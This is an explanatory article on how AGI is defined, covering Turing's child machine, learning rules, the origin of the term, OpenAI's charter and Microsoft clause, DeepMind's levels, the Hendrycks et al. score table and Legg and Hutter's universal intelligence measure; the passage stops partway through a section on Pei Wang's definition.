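# Artificial general intelligence as a self-learning machine: definitions and why its capabilities are hard to anticipate

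## What is a self-learning machine, and how does it differ from narrow AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most intellectual work at roughly the human level or above. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, which is competent only in the task or domain its makers built or trained it for. They often describe the difference in terms of learning. A narrow system has the abilities it came with, while an AGI would be a self-learning machine that acquires new skills and knowledge from its own experience, without anyone redesigning it for each task.

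The ability to learn roughly distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, but many narrow systems also learn, and some very broad systems stop adjusting their own workings once their makers release them. Researchers also disagree about whether the ability to learn is what makes a machine an AGI, or whether only its performance counts.

### Models, parameters, training and use

A model is software that turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the process of adjusting these numbers.

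Suppose a program estimates the price of a house by multiplying its floor area by a single parameter, initially 2,000 euros per square metre. During training, someone shows the program a house of 100 square metres that sold for 250,000 euros. The program estimates 200,000 euros, but a parameter of 2,500 would have given the correct price. The training rule moves the parameter a tenth of the way there, to 2,050, and goes on to the next sale. After a few thousand sales, the parameter barely changes. Training then stops, and people use the program with the parameter fixed.

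A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of parameters or more, compared with the house program's one. Its developers first train it to predict text, and then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks. As with the house program, training is separate from use, and in most of the models that the public uses, a conversation doesn't change the parameters.

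### A chess engine cannot take up bookkeeping

The US legal definition of AI, which appears in the *Glossary* of NTIA (the federal agency that advises on telecommunications), covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A chess engine meets this definition because it takes a board position and chooses a move. The best engines do this far better than any human.

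The chess engine cannot learn bookkeeping. It has no way to take in an invoice and no output that could represent a ledger entry, and an accountant's corrections would not change how it works. A programmer could write a bookkeeping program and sell it with the engine, but that would be a second narrow system and would leave the chess engine unchanged.

A narrow AI system can be an excellent learner within limits that somebody else has set. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, depended heavily on chess knowledge that its engineers put in. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started from the rules of chess and learned by playing millions of games against itself, but neither system could do bookkeeping. DeepMind used the same method for Go and shogi, and trained a separate system for each game.

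### Turing's child machine

The proposal to get a broad mind out of learning goes back to the beginnings of the field. Turing (1950) had described a game, which people now call the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human being in a typed conversation. Near the end of the paper he turned to the practical problem of who was going to write the program. He would be surprised, he wrote, if playing the game well took more than about a billion binary digits of storage, and he himself produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate sixty people might finish in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". (The arithmetic works: sixty people, fifty years and a thousand digits a day come to roughly a billion.)

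Turing wanted a quicker method. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education, and its other experience, so he suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because a small mechanism might be easy to program.

Turing split the job into writing a child program and teaching it, and he expected to get the program wrong at first. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then build a different one and compare. He likened the procedure to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. It should be faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

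Turing suggested teaching the machine with rewards and punishments, which he defined without reference to feelings. A reward signal raises the probability that the events just before it will happen again, and a punishment signal lowers it. Engineers still train machines on this principle, now called reinforcement learning. Turing also saw that if the teacher has no other channel, the amount of information reaching the pupil cannot exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would end up "very sore indeed". The machine would therefore need a language in which the teacher could give it orders directly. Turing had built one such child machine and taught it a few things, but he admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

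Turing addressed a puzzle that still confuses people: how learning can change a computer's rules if those rules determine in advance how it will react to anything that happens to it. He answered that the most basic rules never change, and that learning changes other rules, "of a rather less pretentious kind", which hold only temporarily. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it stays in place while the laws made under it change.

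### Learning in one line

Turing's two layers fit into a short formula. The version here comes from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether AI systems improve with experience at professional work:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, and s stands for anything else the system has stored for later use, such as notes, records of past cases or saved procedures. The experience, e, includes any feedback that came with it. U is the learning rule, which takes the old parameters, the old store and the new experience and returns new parameters and a new store. The subscript n counts the updates. In the house example, θ is the 2,000, e is the sale at 250,000 euros, U is the rule about moving a tenth of the way, and s is empty.

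A fixed program stays the same no matter how often it runs. A pocket calculator, for example, does its thousandth sum exactly as well as its first.

During training, the learning rule updates a model's parameters θ an enormous number of times. If the model's makers then freeze it, θ stays constant, but the model can still do something that looks like learning. If you show an LLM three worked examples in a notation you have just invented, it will often get the fourth one right. Researchers call this in-context learning. The improvement comes from information in the model's current input and changes no parameters, so it disappears when you start a new conversation without the examples.

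In a system that goes on learning in use, U keeps running after release. It can change θ, as training does. It can also leave θ alone and change only the store:

Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

This second route is important in 2026 because it lets a frozen model use lessons from earlier jobs. The software around the model, known as the harness, supplies its memory, tools and instructions. If an AI agent calls a tool incorrectly and the call fails, the harness can save a note about the failure and add it to the model's input the next time the tool comes up. Under the definition in the *Continual Learning Exam*, this is learning just as much as a parameter change is, but only if later work improves. Experiments are needed to determine how far good notes can replace parameter changes.

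Continual learning means making lasting improvements over a sequence of tasks while keeping what was useful in earlier knowledge. Keeping earlier knowledge is difficult for neural networks. Research in 1989 showed that training a network on new material could overwrite what it had learned before, because the same parameters are used for both. This is called catastrophic forgetting. If the house program were trained on sales in Paris and then for a month on sales in remote villages, its one number would drift down until its estimates for Paris were useless.

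U has a subscript because the update rule can itself change. A system might revise the way it learns, for instance by adopting a better procedure for checking its own notes, and the next update then runs under a different rule. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when the change lasts and makes later improvements better. Ordinary learning does not require it, just as a student can learn a lot of history without getting better at studying.

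AlphaZero had a very good learning rule, but each trained system was narrow because the only experience, e, it could take in was games of one kind, and its parameters could hold only skill at that game. A self-learning machine in the sense that matters for AGI needs a learning rule, U, that can turn very different sorts of experience, such as invoices and chess games, into skill without an engineer rebuilding it each time.

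### Where the term "AGI" came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where Gubrud (1997) worried about arms races between countries with fully automated military production. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to name the machines that would do the automating. They would be at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and able to take a human's place at nearly every stage of industrial or military work, from organising a mine to planning a battle. The definition includes learning, in the word "acquire", but mostly emphasises replacing people.

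The phrase did not catch on then, and others came up with it again a few years later. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too provocative. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was not especially fond of it, but nothing better came up. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

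Goertzel had two objections to the obvious alternative, "strong AI". It implied calling other people's systems "weak AI", which was needlessly rude and a poor description of a strong chess player like Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Another attraction of "general" was that it recalled the g factor, psychologists' term for the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

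The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) was meant to exclude systems built for particular domains. Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, describes how mainstream AI drifted in the 1970s and 1980s from thinking machines towards special-purpose solutions. Many of the researchers who adopted the new label saw AGI as the original AI and added the "G" to distinguish their work. About forty of them met at a workshop in 2006, and regular conferences followed from 2008, but they did not agree on a definition. Critics sometimes took "general" to mean able to solve every problem. Wang and Goertzel rejected that reading in 2007. An AGI in their sense has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience", so the claim is about what the machine can learn rather than what it can already do.

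Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar account of the term in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said it arose because people wanted the opposite of narrow AI, such as a chess program that could beat Kasparov but do nothing else. He thinks the term overshot, because if an AGI must already be able to do every job, no human qualifies. People lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn what they need as they go. Like Turing, who compared a learning machine to a child, Sutskever would rather picture a young learner, in his case a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old who knows very little and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor.

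### Generality is not the same as level

Two other ideas have stuck to AGI over the years, and both come off without much trouble.

AGI is distinct from superintelligence, which means ability far above the human level. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats level of intelligence as a second dimension, independent of generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but extremely narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could be asked about almost anything. Generality also comes in degrees, and Goertzel concedes that no real system will be completely general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a related term, "general-purpose AI", by a system's ability to perform a wide variety of tasks, with no mention of human level. AGI, as most people use the term, requires both breadth and a decent level of intelligence. Many of the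 field's pioneers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence, since they saw no reason why the human level should be a ceiling, but that is a prediction about what comes after AGI and should not be part of its definition.

A self-learning machine might learn bookkeeping, and then law, without being conscious. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained to Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean either superintelligence or something with a soul. The founding texts do not support this usage. Gubrud wrote that such systems need not be conscious, and Turing's rewards and punishments work whether or not the machine feels anything. Whether the machine would be conscious is a serious question, but the answer would not tell us what it can do.

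In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out, and no generally accepted test exists. Researchers can test for AGI today if it is defined by what a system can already do, but a definition based on what a system can learn requires testing it on things it has never encountered.

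A machine that meets the learning standard is harder to predict than a narrow one. Anyone who knows that a chess engine is built to play chess knows roughly what it will be able to do next year. A child machine's abilities depend on its later experience as well as its design, and Turing expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

The AI systems of 2026 can handle many kinds of tasks, some far better than people do. Most of them are models whose weights stay fixed after training and that store new information in external notes. It is unclear whether they show what a machine that learned for itself could do, or when one might arrive.

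## Which definitions judge AGI by what a system can already do?

Some researchers and companies define AGI purely by performance, regardless of how a system gained its abilities or whether it will ever gain more. They give the system work and compare its results with what people produce. Their proposals differ over which work to set and which people to compare with, and those choices largely determine whether a system counts as AGI.

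### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs a person at every step. "Outperform" means that matching humans is not enough, and "most" allows the system to fail at many jobs. The definition does not mention learning, although a lot of paid work requires it. A bookkeeper, for example, has to learn each client's habits and remember them from month to month.

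The charter doesn't specify how to count. Counting jobs, hours or wages can give different answers, and it is unclear whether manual work belongs in the total. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean doing what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's definition has also shifted toward cognitive work as others have repeated it. Fortune (2025) gave it as doing most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human, which excludes plumbing and requires a system only to match people rather than outperform them.

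This looseness does little harm in a mission statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that people would probably disagree even about the year it arrived. But OpenAI had also signed a contract that depended on identifying when AGI had been reached.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019 and became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology. Under a clause in the partnership, Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows the wording through seven years of announcements. For most of that time, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

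The charter's wording could hardly settle a dispute of that size. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that the companies' 2023 agreement instead defined AGI by profit. OpenAI would have achieved it only once it had systems able to generate the maximum total profit due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can check a profit, though they may disagree about a forecast of one. But profit also depends on the market. A system that could do anything a person can would fail this test if competitors had driven its price close to zero.

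In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). A declaration would now have smaller consequences, because Microsoft had secured rights to models and products through 2032, including models from after AGI. But verification would still have ended the revenue-sharing agreement and, if it came before 2030, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The announcement included no criteria for the panel, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how its members were supposed to decide.

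Within six months the question no longer applied, because on 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced terms that replaced the test with dates. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the clause had ended, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. By September, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman was telling reporters that AGI had become more of a spiritual concept.

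Commercial motives may explain the change as well as a flaw in the definition would. Still, the two companies had good lawyers and strong reasons to be precise, and they tied their agreement first to a sum of money, then to a panel's decision, and finally to fixed dates.

### Google DeepMind's levels

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", places each system in a grid instead of defining a single moment when AGI arrives. One side of the grid is performance. The first level above software with no AI is Emerging, where a system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better. A Competent system does at least as well as half of the adults who have the skill (the 50th percentile). An Expert system reaches at least the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso system reaches at least the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms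 everyone.

The other axis of the grid is generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level, and it has only two values, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a Virtuoso Narrow AI.

A general system has to reach its level across most tasks. Suppose a system beats 95% of skilled adults at five tasks out of ten, but only 30% at the other five. It does not qualify as Competent because it reaches that level on only half the tasks, however well it does on those. Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models of the time, including ChatGPT, as Emerging AGI.

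In this scheme, learning new skills is one of the things a general system should be able to do. Autonomy, which is part of OpenAI's definition, has a separate scale because how much freedom people give a system is different from how well it performs. A system also doesn't need to be in use yet to be judged. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists a focus on potential over deployment as one of the paper's six principles.

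Morris and colleagues presented their grid without tests, and did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to establish the human comparison. Meredith Ringel Morris told Scientific American that choosing the tasks was still an active area of research. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five degrees of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of rival definitions, argues that the levels make it harder to shift the standard for AGI, since there is no single threshold to change. But it finds no settled procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. The laboratory, which also builds Gemini, still makes those decisions.

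In March 2026 another Google DeepMind team, including Morris and the company's co-founder Shane Legg, proposed a way to build the tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

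Testers would give a system a broad set of unpublished tasks for each faculty, and give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what share of those people the system outperforms in each faculty, without combining the results into an overall score. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a significant weakness in even one faculty would leave a system unable to do some real tasks that most people can do.

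The profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems, because much of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition still lacks good tests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build such tests. The human comparison group has also changed since 2023, from skilled adults to a cross-section of educated adults. A system that drafts contracts better than half of that cross-section may still draft them worse than nearly all lawyers.

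### A well-educated adult, in ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed performance definition and scores real systems against it. An AGI must match or surpass a well-educated adult in both the breadth ("versatility") and the depth ("proficiency") of its mental skills. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of the field's best-known critics.

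They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving many tests to many people and using a statistical method called factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one vocabulary test also tend to do well on another, but not especially well at rotating shapes mentally, then vocabulary and rotation probably draw on different abilities. Based on more than a century of such studies, the theory places general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, a set of broad abilities below it, and many narrow ones, such as induction or spatial scanning, at the bottom. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow the theory, explicitly or not. Kevin McGrew, one of its architects, is a co-author.

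Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities and weighted each at 10%. Only a system that passes everything, scoring 100%, counts as AGI. The October 2025 paper includes scores for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From single letters to long documents | 6% | 10% |
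| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and altering information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what happened in earlier sessions | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
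| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present these results still listed only the same two models, so the 57% score applies to a system from 2025 and not to any current one.

To test school knowledge, the authors adapted Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils sit for college credit. A top mark in one science earns 1%, and top marks in two earn the full 2%. To test induction, they adapted Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern of shapes. They kept two sets private so that no model could have trained on them, and presented each set both in pictures and in words. In each format, a system scores nothing below the human median, 1% between the median and the 90th percentile, and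 2% above that.

The adaptation test is a card-sorting task in which the tester says only "right" or "wrong" and then changes the rule without warning. A system passes if it makes fewer than fifteen errors. In the simpler storage tests, the tester might tell the system a 3,000-word story or teach it a cipher, give it 48 hours' worth of other experience, then open a new session with internet search switched off and ask about the story or cipher.

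Published benchmarks are mostly evidence that a system can do a task, not a definition of the task. A tester should also rephrase the questions to catch a model that has memorised the answers. Somebody has to grade the results, and the authors accept that different graders may reach different totals.

GPT-5 scored thirty points higher than GPT-4. Seven of those points came from reasoning, six from mathematics, and ten from vision and hearing combined, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change.

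### Nine perfect domains and no memory

A system that is perfect in nine domains but stores no long-term memories would score 9 × 10% + 0% = 90%. A system that scored nine-tenths in every domain would also get 90%, but the two would be very different to work with. If you taught the first system how you file invoices on Monday, it would have forgotten by Tuesday.

The 90% also depends on how the domains are weighted. If storage had a weight of *w*, the forgetful system would score 100% − *w*, so anyone who considered memory half of intelligence would give it 50%. If the ten domain scores were multiplied instead of added, it would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth and say that other weightings could be reasonable.

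This machine could arguably be called a near-AGI, because it could do any mental task that fits into one session, which covers a great deal of work. It might also lack only one component. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a candidate, a small add-on to the model whose parameters keep adjusting to new experience.

The authors, however, write that a kind of amnesia would severely limit such a system despite its high total, and they advise publishing the whole profile beside the score. They concede that the total could mislead, and they compare a mind to an engine, which is held back by its weakest part however good the others are. If the comparison holds, adding up scores for separate abilities is a poor way to estimate what the whole system can do.

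As a self-learning machine, the forgetful machine lacks the essential part, because no experience changes its θ or its store s, in the notation of the earlier learning rule. Two years of work added thirty points in other areas and none in storage. Whether the machine is near to AGI depends on how hard the missing part is to build, which a score doesn't measure.

Developers can partly hide such a gap by relying on another strength, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". Their main example is putting a project's whole history into a very long context window (the text a model can take in at once), so that working memory stands in for stored memory. This takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated context. Similarly, a search tool can hide a model's unreliable recall of facts, but it does not give the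 model a record of its own experience.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any tools its makers built in. They argue that companies often don't disclose a system's components and may not be able to separate them. They admit that this is a bit like deciding that a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also admit that a history quiz no longer measures memory if the system can look up the answers. They want human participants to have the same tools.

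A frozen model whose harness stores good notes could do well on memory under DeepMind's approach, while Hendrycks and colleagues would suspect that the notes were masking a weakness in the model's own memory. DeepMind's approach suits an employer better, because the work gets done either way. The stricter test is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the notes will still be enough for a job that lasts a year.

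### Why measure performance at all

Morris gave a practical reason for focusing on results. She told Scientific American that how language models produce their output is an important scientific question, but that she and her colleagues wanted to acknowledge what was already happening. Regulators and employers likewise have to deal with what these systems already do.

A written standard also guards against a habit described by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, of dismissing a skill as mere mechanism as soon as a machine acquires it. According to Scientific American's later article, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 barely made the news when it passed the Turing test in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues can't discount card sorting in this way without anyone noticing, because they have published a limit of fifteen errors. Developers could also see from their profile exactly where systems fell short in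 2025.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in a machine?

Exams work for people because the abilities they test usually come with others they don't. The bar exam doesn't check whether a candidate can remember a client's name or notice that a witness is frightened, since nearly everyone who passes can do these things too. A machine might pass without these other abilities. Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine that matches a human's score can't necessarily do what that human could. She added that popular tests don't distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that is flexible.

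The two teams recommend private questions, rephrased questions and outside auditors, which address fairly well the worry that a system is repeating its training data. A harder problem is that a machine's score on one ability may not predict its other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this may be true even of on-the-spot reasoning, which strongly predicts how people do on other tests. They therefore give it 10% of the total score, the same as every other category, and test narrow abilities one at a time instead of inferring them.

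This addresses the weights but not the categories. The ten domains are based largely on how abilities cluster in people, and abilities might cluster differently in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research in which many abilities of AI systems rose together with the computing power used in training. That is some evidence of a common factor, but even unrelated abilities will correlate if they both grow with computing power.

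Burnell and colleagues also concede that some parts of human cognition may not matter in machines, and that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. They therefore want anyone who deploys a system to test it on the actual job as well. That seems right, so a good profile justifies trying a system on a job but doesn't prove that the system can do it.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further and denies that general intelligence exists, in people or machines. She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that these can conflict. For example, young children learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. If she is right, AGI can't be defined by one underlying quantity. It could still be defined by a profile of ten separate abilities, although the trade-offs she describes might make it hard to score well on all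 ten at once.

### Valuable work changes when machines do it

Under OpenAI's definition, a machine can stop being an AGI without changing, because the value of the work it does can fall. Test batteries avoid this problem. Suppose people earn 100 units of wages, 60 of them for tasks at which a new machine outperforms them. The machine does most of the valuable work better than people do, so it is an AGI. Firms buy it, and the price of those tasks falls from 60 units to 10, while the remaining tasks still earn 40. The machine now outperforms people at only 10 of the 50 units of work, so it no longer meets the definition.

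A defender of the charter could fix the list of work at one date, as statisticians fix a basket of goods to measure inflation. But the charter gives no date, and the choice would matter a lot. Most people farmed in 1800, so under a list from that year, a fleet of self-driving farm machines might come close to qualifying as AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic tests for a related reason, which is that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They reserve a different term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. This makes their standard more stable, but by their own account the score does not directly predict automation. Someone who wants to know about jobs would learn more from the charter's definition, even though that standard shifts over time.

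### Tasks that are not on the list

Hendrycks and colleagues' tests exclude physical skills, and their examples are in English and sometimes specific to the United States. They also note that an AI able to engineer a pandemic, or to run a sophisticated cyberattack on a power grid, could arrive before or after AGI. A security official can therefore learn very little about either danger from a total score of 57%.

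Their defence is that the list names abilities, which carry over to new tasks. A person who can reason, read, plan and remember can take up a job that didn't exist when the psychologist wrote the test. For machines, though, this defence depends on test results being linked to other abilities, and Mitchell doubts that link.

It also covers only what people can do. Burnell and colleagues are certain that AI systems will develop abilities that don't fit their ten faculties, and some already have. A few systems perceive the world through lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and others generate images directly. The team plans to revise the list as these abilities appear, so each one will have to appear before anyone can test for it.

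If a machine could learn unlisted tasks for itself, the length of the list would matter much less. Burnell and colleagues treat learning as one of ten faculties, while the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn.

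## Which definitions make the ability to learn the test of AGI?

A machine may do bookkeeping well because the ability was built in, as chess is in a chess engine, rather than learned. Researchers who define AGI by learning want to know how well a machine handles unfamiliar tasks, so they need a way to compare machines on tasks that nobody has listed in advance. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring performance across every task that a computer could set. Pei Wang focused on the conditions under which a system has to work, and François Chollet on how much experience it needs to learn.

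### Reward in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed some 70 definitions of intelligence into one: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this definition into a formula. In their terms, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions. The response includes a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing.

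One example is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins strongly favour heads, two is the better guess, and a player who keeps count of the results will discover this after some rounds.

The formula adds up an agent's results over all such environments:

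Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ (upsilon) stands for the agent's universal intelligence, π (pi) for the agent and μ (mu) for an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. E is the set of environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

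Weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, which cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight so that agents would gain, on average, from preferring simple explanations. People also prefer simple explanations in intelligence tests. When a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

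The formula has no explicit term for learning, but learning matters because the agent isn't told which environment it is in and has to work out from its observations and rewards which actions are rewarded. Deep Blue would do superbly at chess and badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter reckon it ranks below a very basic program that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation. The top score goes to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter described in 2000. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts AIXI among the earliest attempts to define intelligence universally. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

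In principle, an enormous table with a stored response to every possible history could match a learner's score. Legg and Hutter accept this and write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent gets its results efficiently. Their definition therefore still measures performance, but it covers so many environments that any machine small enough to build would have to learn in order to score well.

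### Three environments and one bit

Three environments are enough to show how the sum works. A specialist gets a perfect score in environment A and zero in the other two, while a generalist gets 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | Complexity K | Weight 2^(−K) | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.6 |
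| **Weighted total** | | | **0.25** | **0.2625** |

The generalist wins narrowly. Now suppose A has a complexity of 1 instead of 2. Its weight doubles to 0.5, so the specialist scores 0.5 and the generalist scores 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.125 + 0.0625) = 0.4125. The specialist is now well ahead, though neither agent has changed.

Complexity can shift like this because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for setting up a chessboard can describe chess in very few bits. Legg and Hutter therefore have to fix a reference machine, an idealised computer whose language everyone uses to measure K. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. Those extra bits matter because the formula uses K as an exponent, and one bit was enough to reverse the ranking of the specialist and the generalist.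 They would hardly matter if K ran to millions of bits and were all you wanted to know.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can bring any program's score as close to the maximum as you like, even if the program does nothing. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does what that program would do, but gives no reward ever again once the agent does anything else. On some reference machines, this environment has such a short description that it dominates the sum. By a similar construction, AIXI, which is perfect on its own reference machine, scores almost zero on another.

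Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machine was simple. The machines in the 2015 proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. One attempt failed because the mathematical object it needed does not exist. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translator to some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine. Hendrycks and colleagues faced a similar choice when they set weights for their ten domains, though readers can see the weights they chose.

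Even with an agreed machine, nobody could calculate the score, because no program can find K for every environment. Proving that a description is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, and you can't always tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Joel Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. A practical version would test an agent on a large sample of randomly generated environments and replace K with something computable.

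Legg and Hutter's definition cannot be computed, and they defend this by comparing it to randomness. No finite set of tests can prove that a sequence of digits is random, but if we defined randomness as passing the tests we happen to have, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. The comparison is a good defence of the definition as an ideal and also shows why a fixed list of tasks is a risky definition of AGI, but it doesn't help with the problem of the reference machine.

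### Learning without enough knowledge or time

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". By this definition, an agent with unlimited computing time, which AIXI needs, is not intelligent at all, however much reward it collects. Knowledge is insufficient when what the system knows doesn't settle the question. Resources are insufficient when the system has to act before it could consider everything relevant. For example, a bookkeeper finishing the accounts at the end of the day might find an undated invoice from a supplier who has already gone home. The bookkeeper lacks both the date and the time to look into it, so they guess from similar cases. If the guess turns out to be wrong, they will handle the next such invoice differently.

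An ordinary program that sorts a list has enough knowledge and resources for its task. It applies the same method every time, and the method is sure to work. In his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang contrasts such fixed methods with human thinking. People learn most of their solutions, so the same person may solve the same problem differently at different times, because of what has happened in between.

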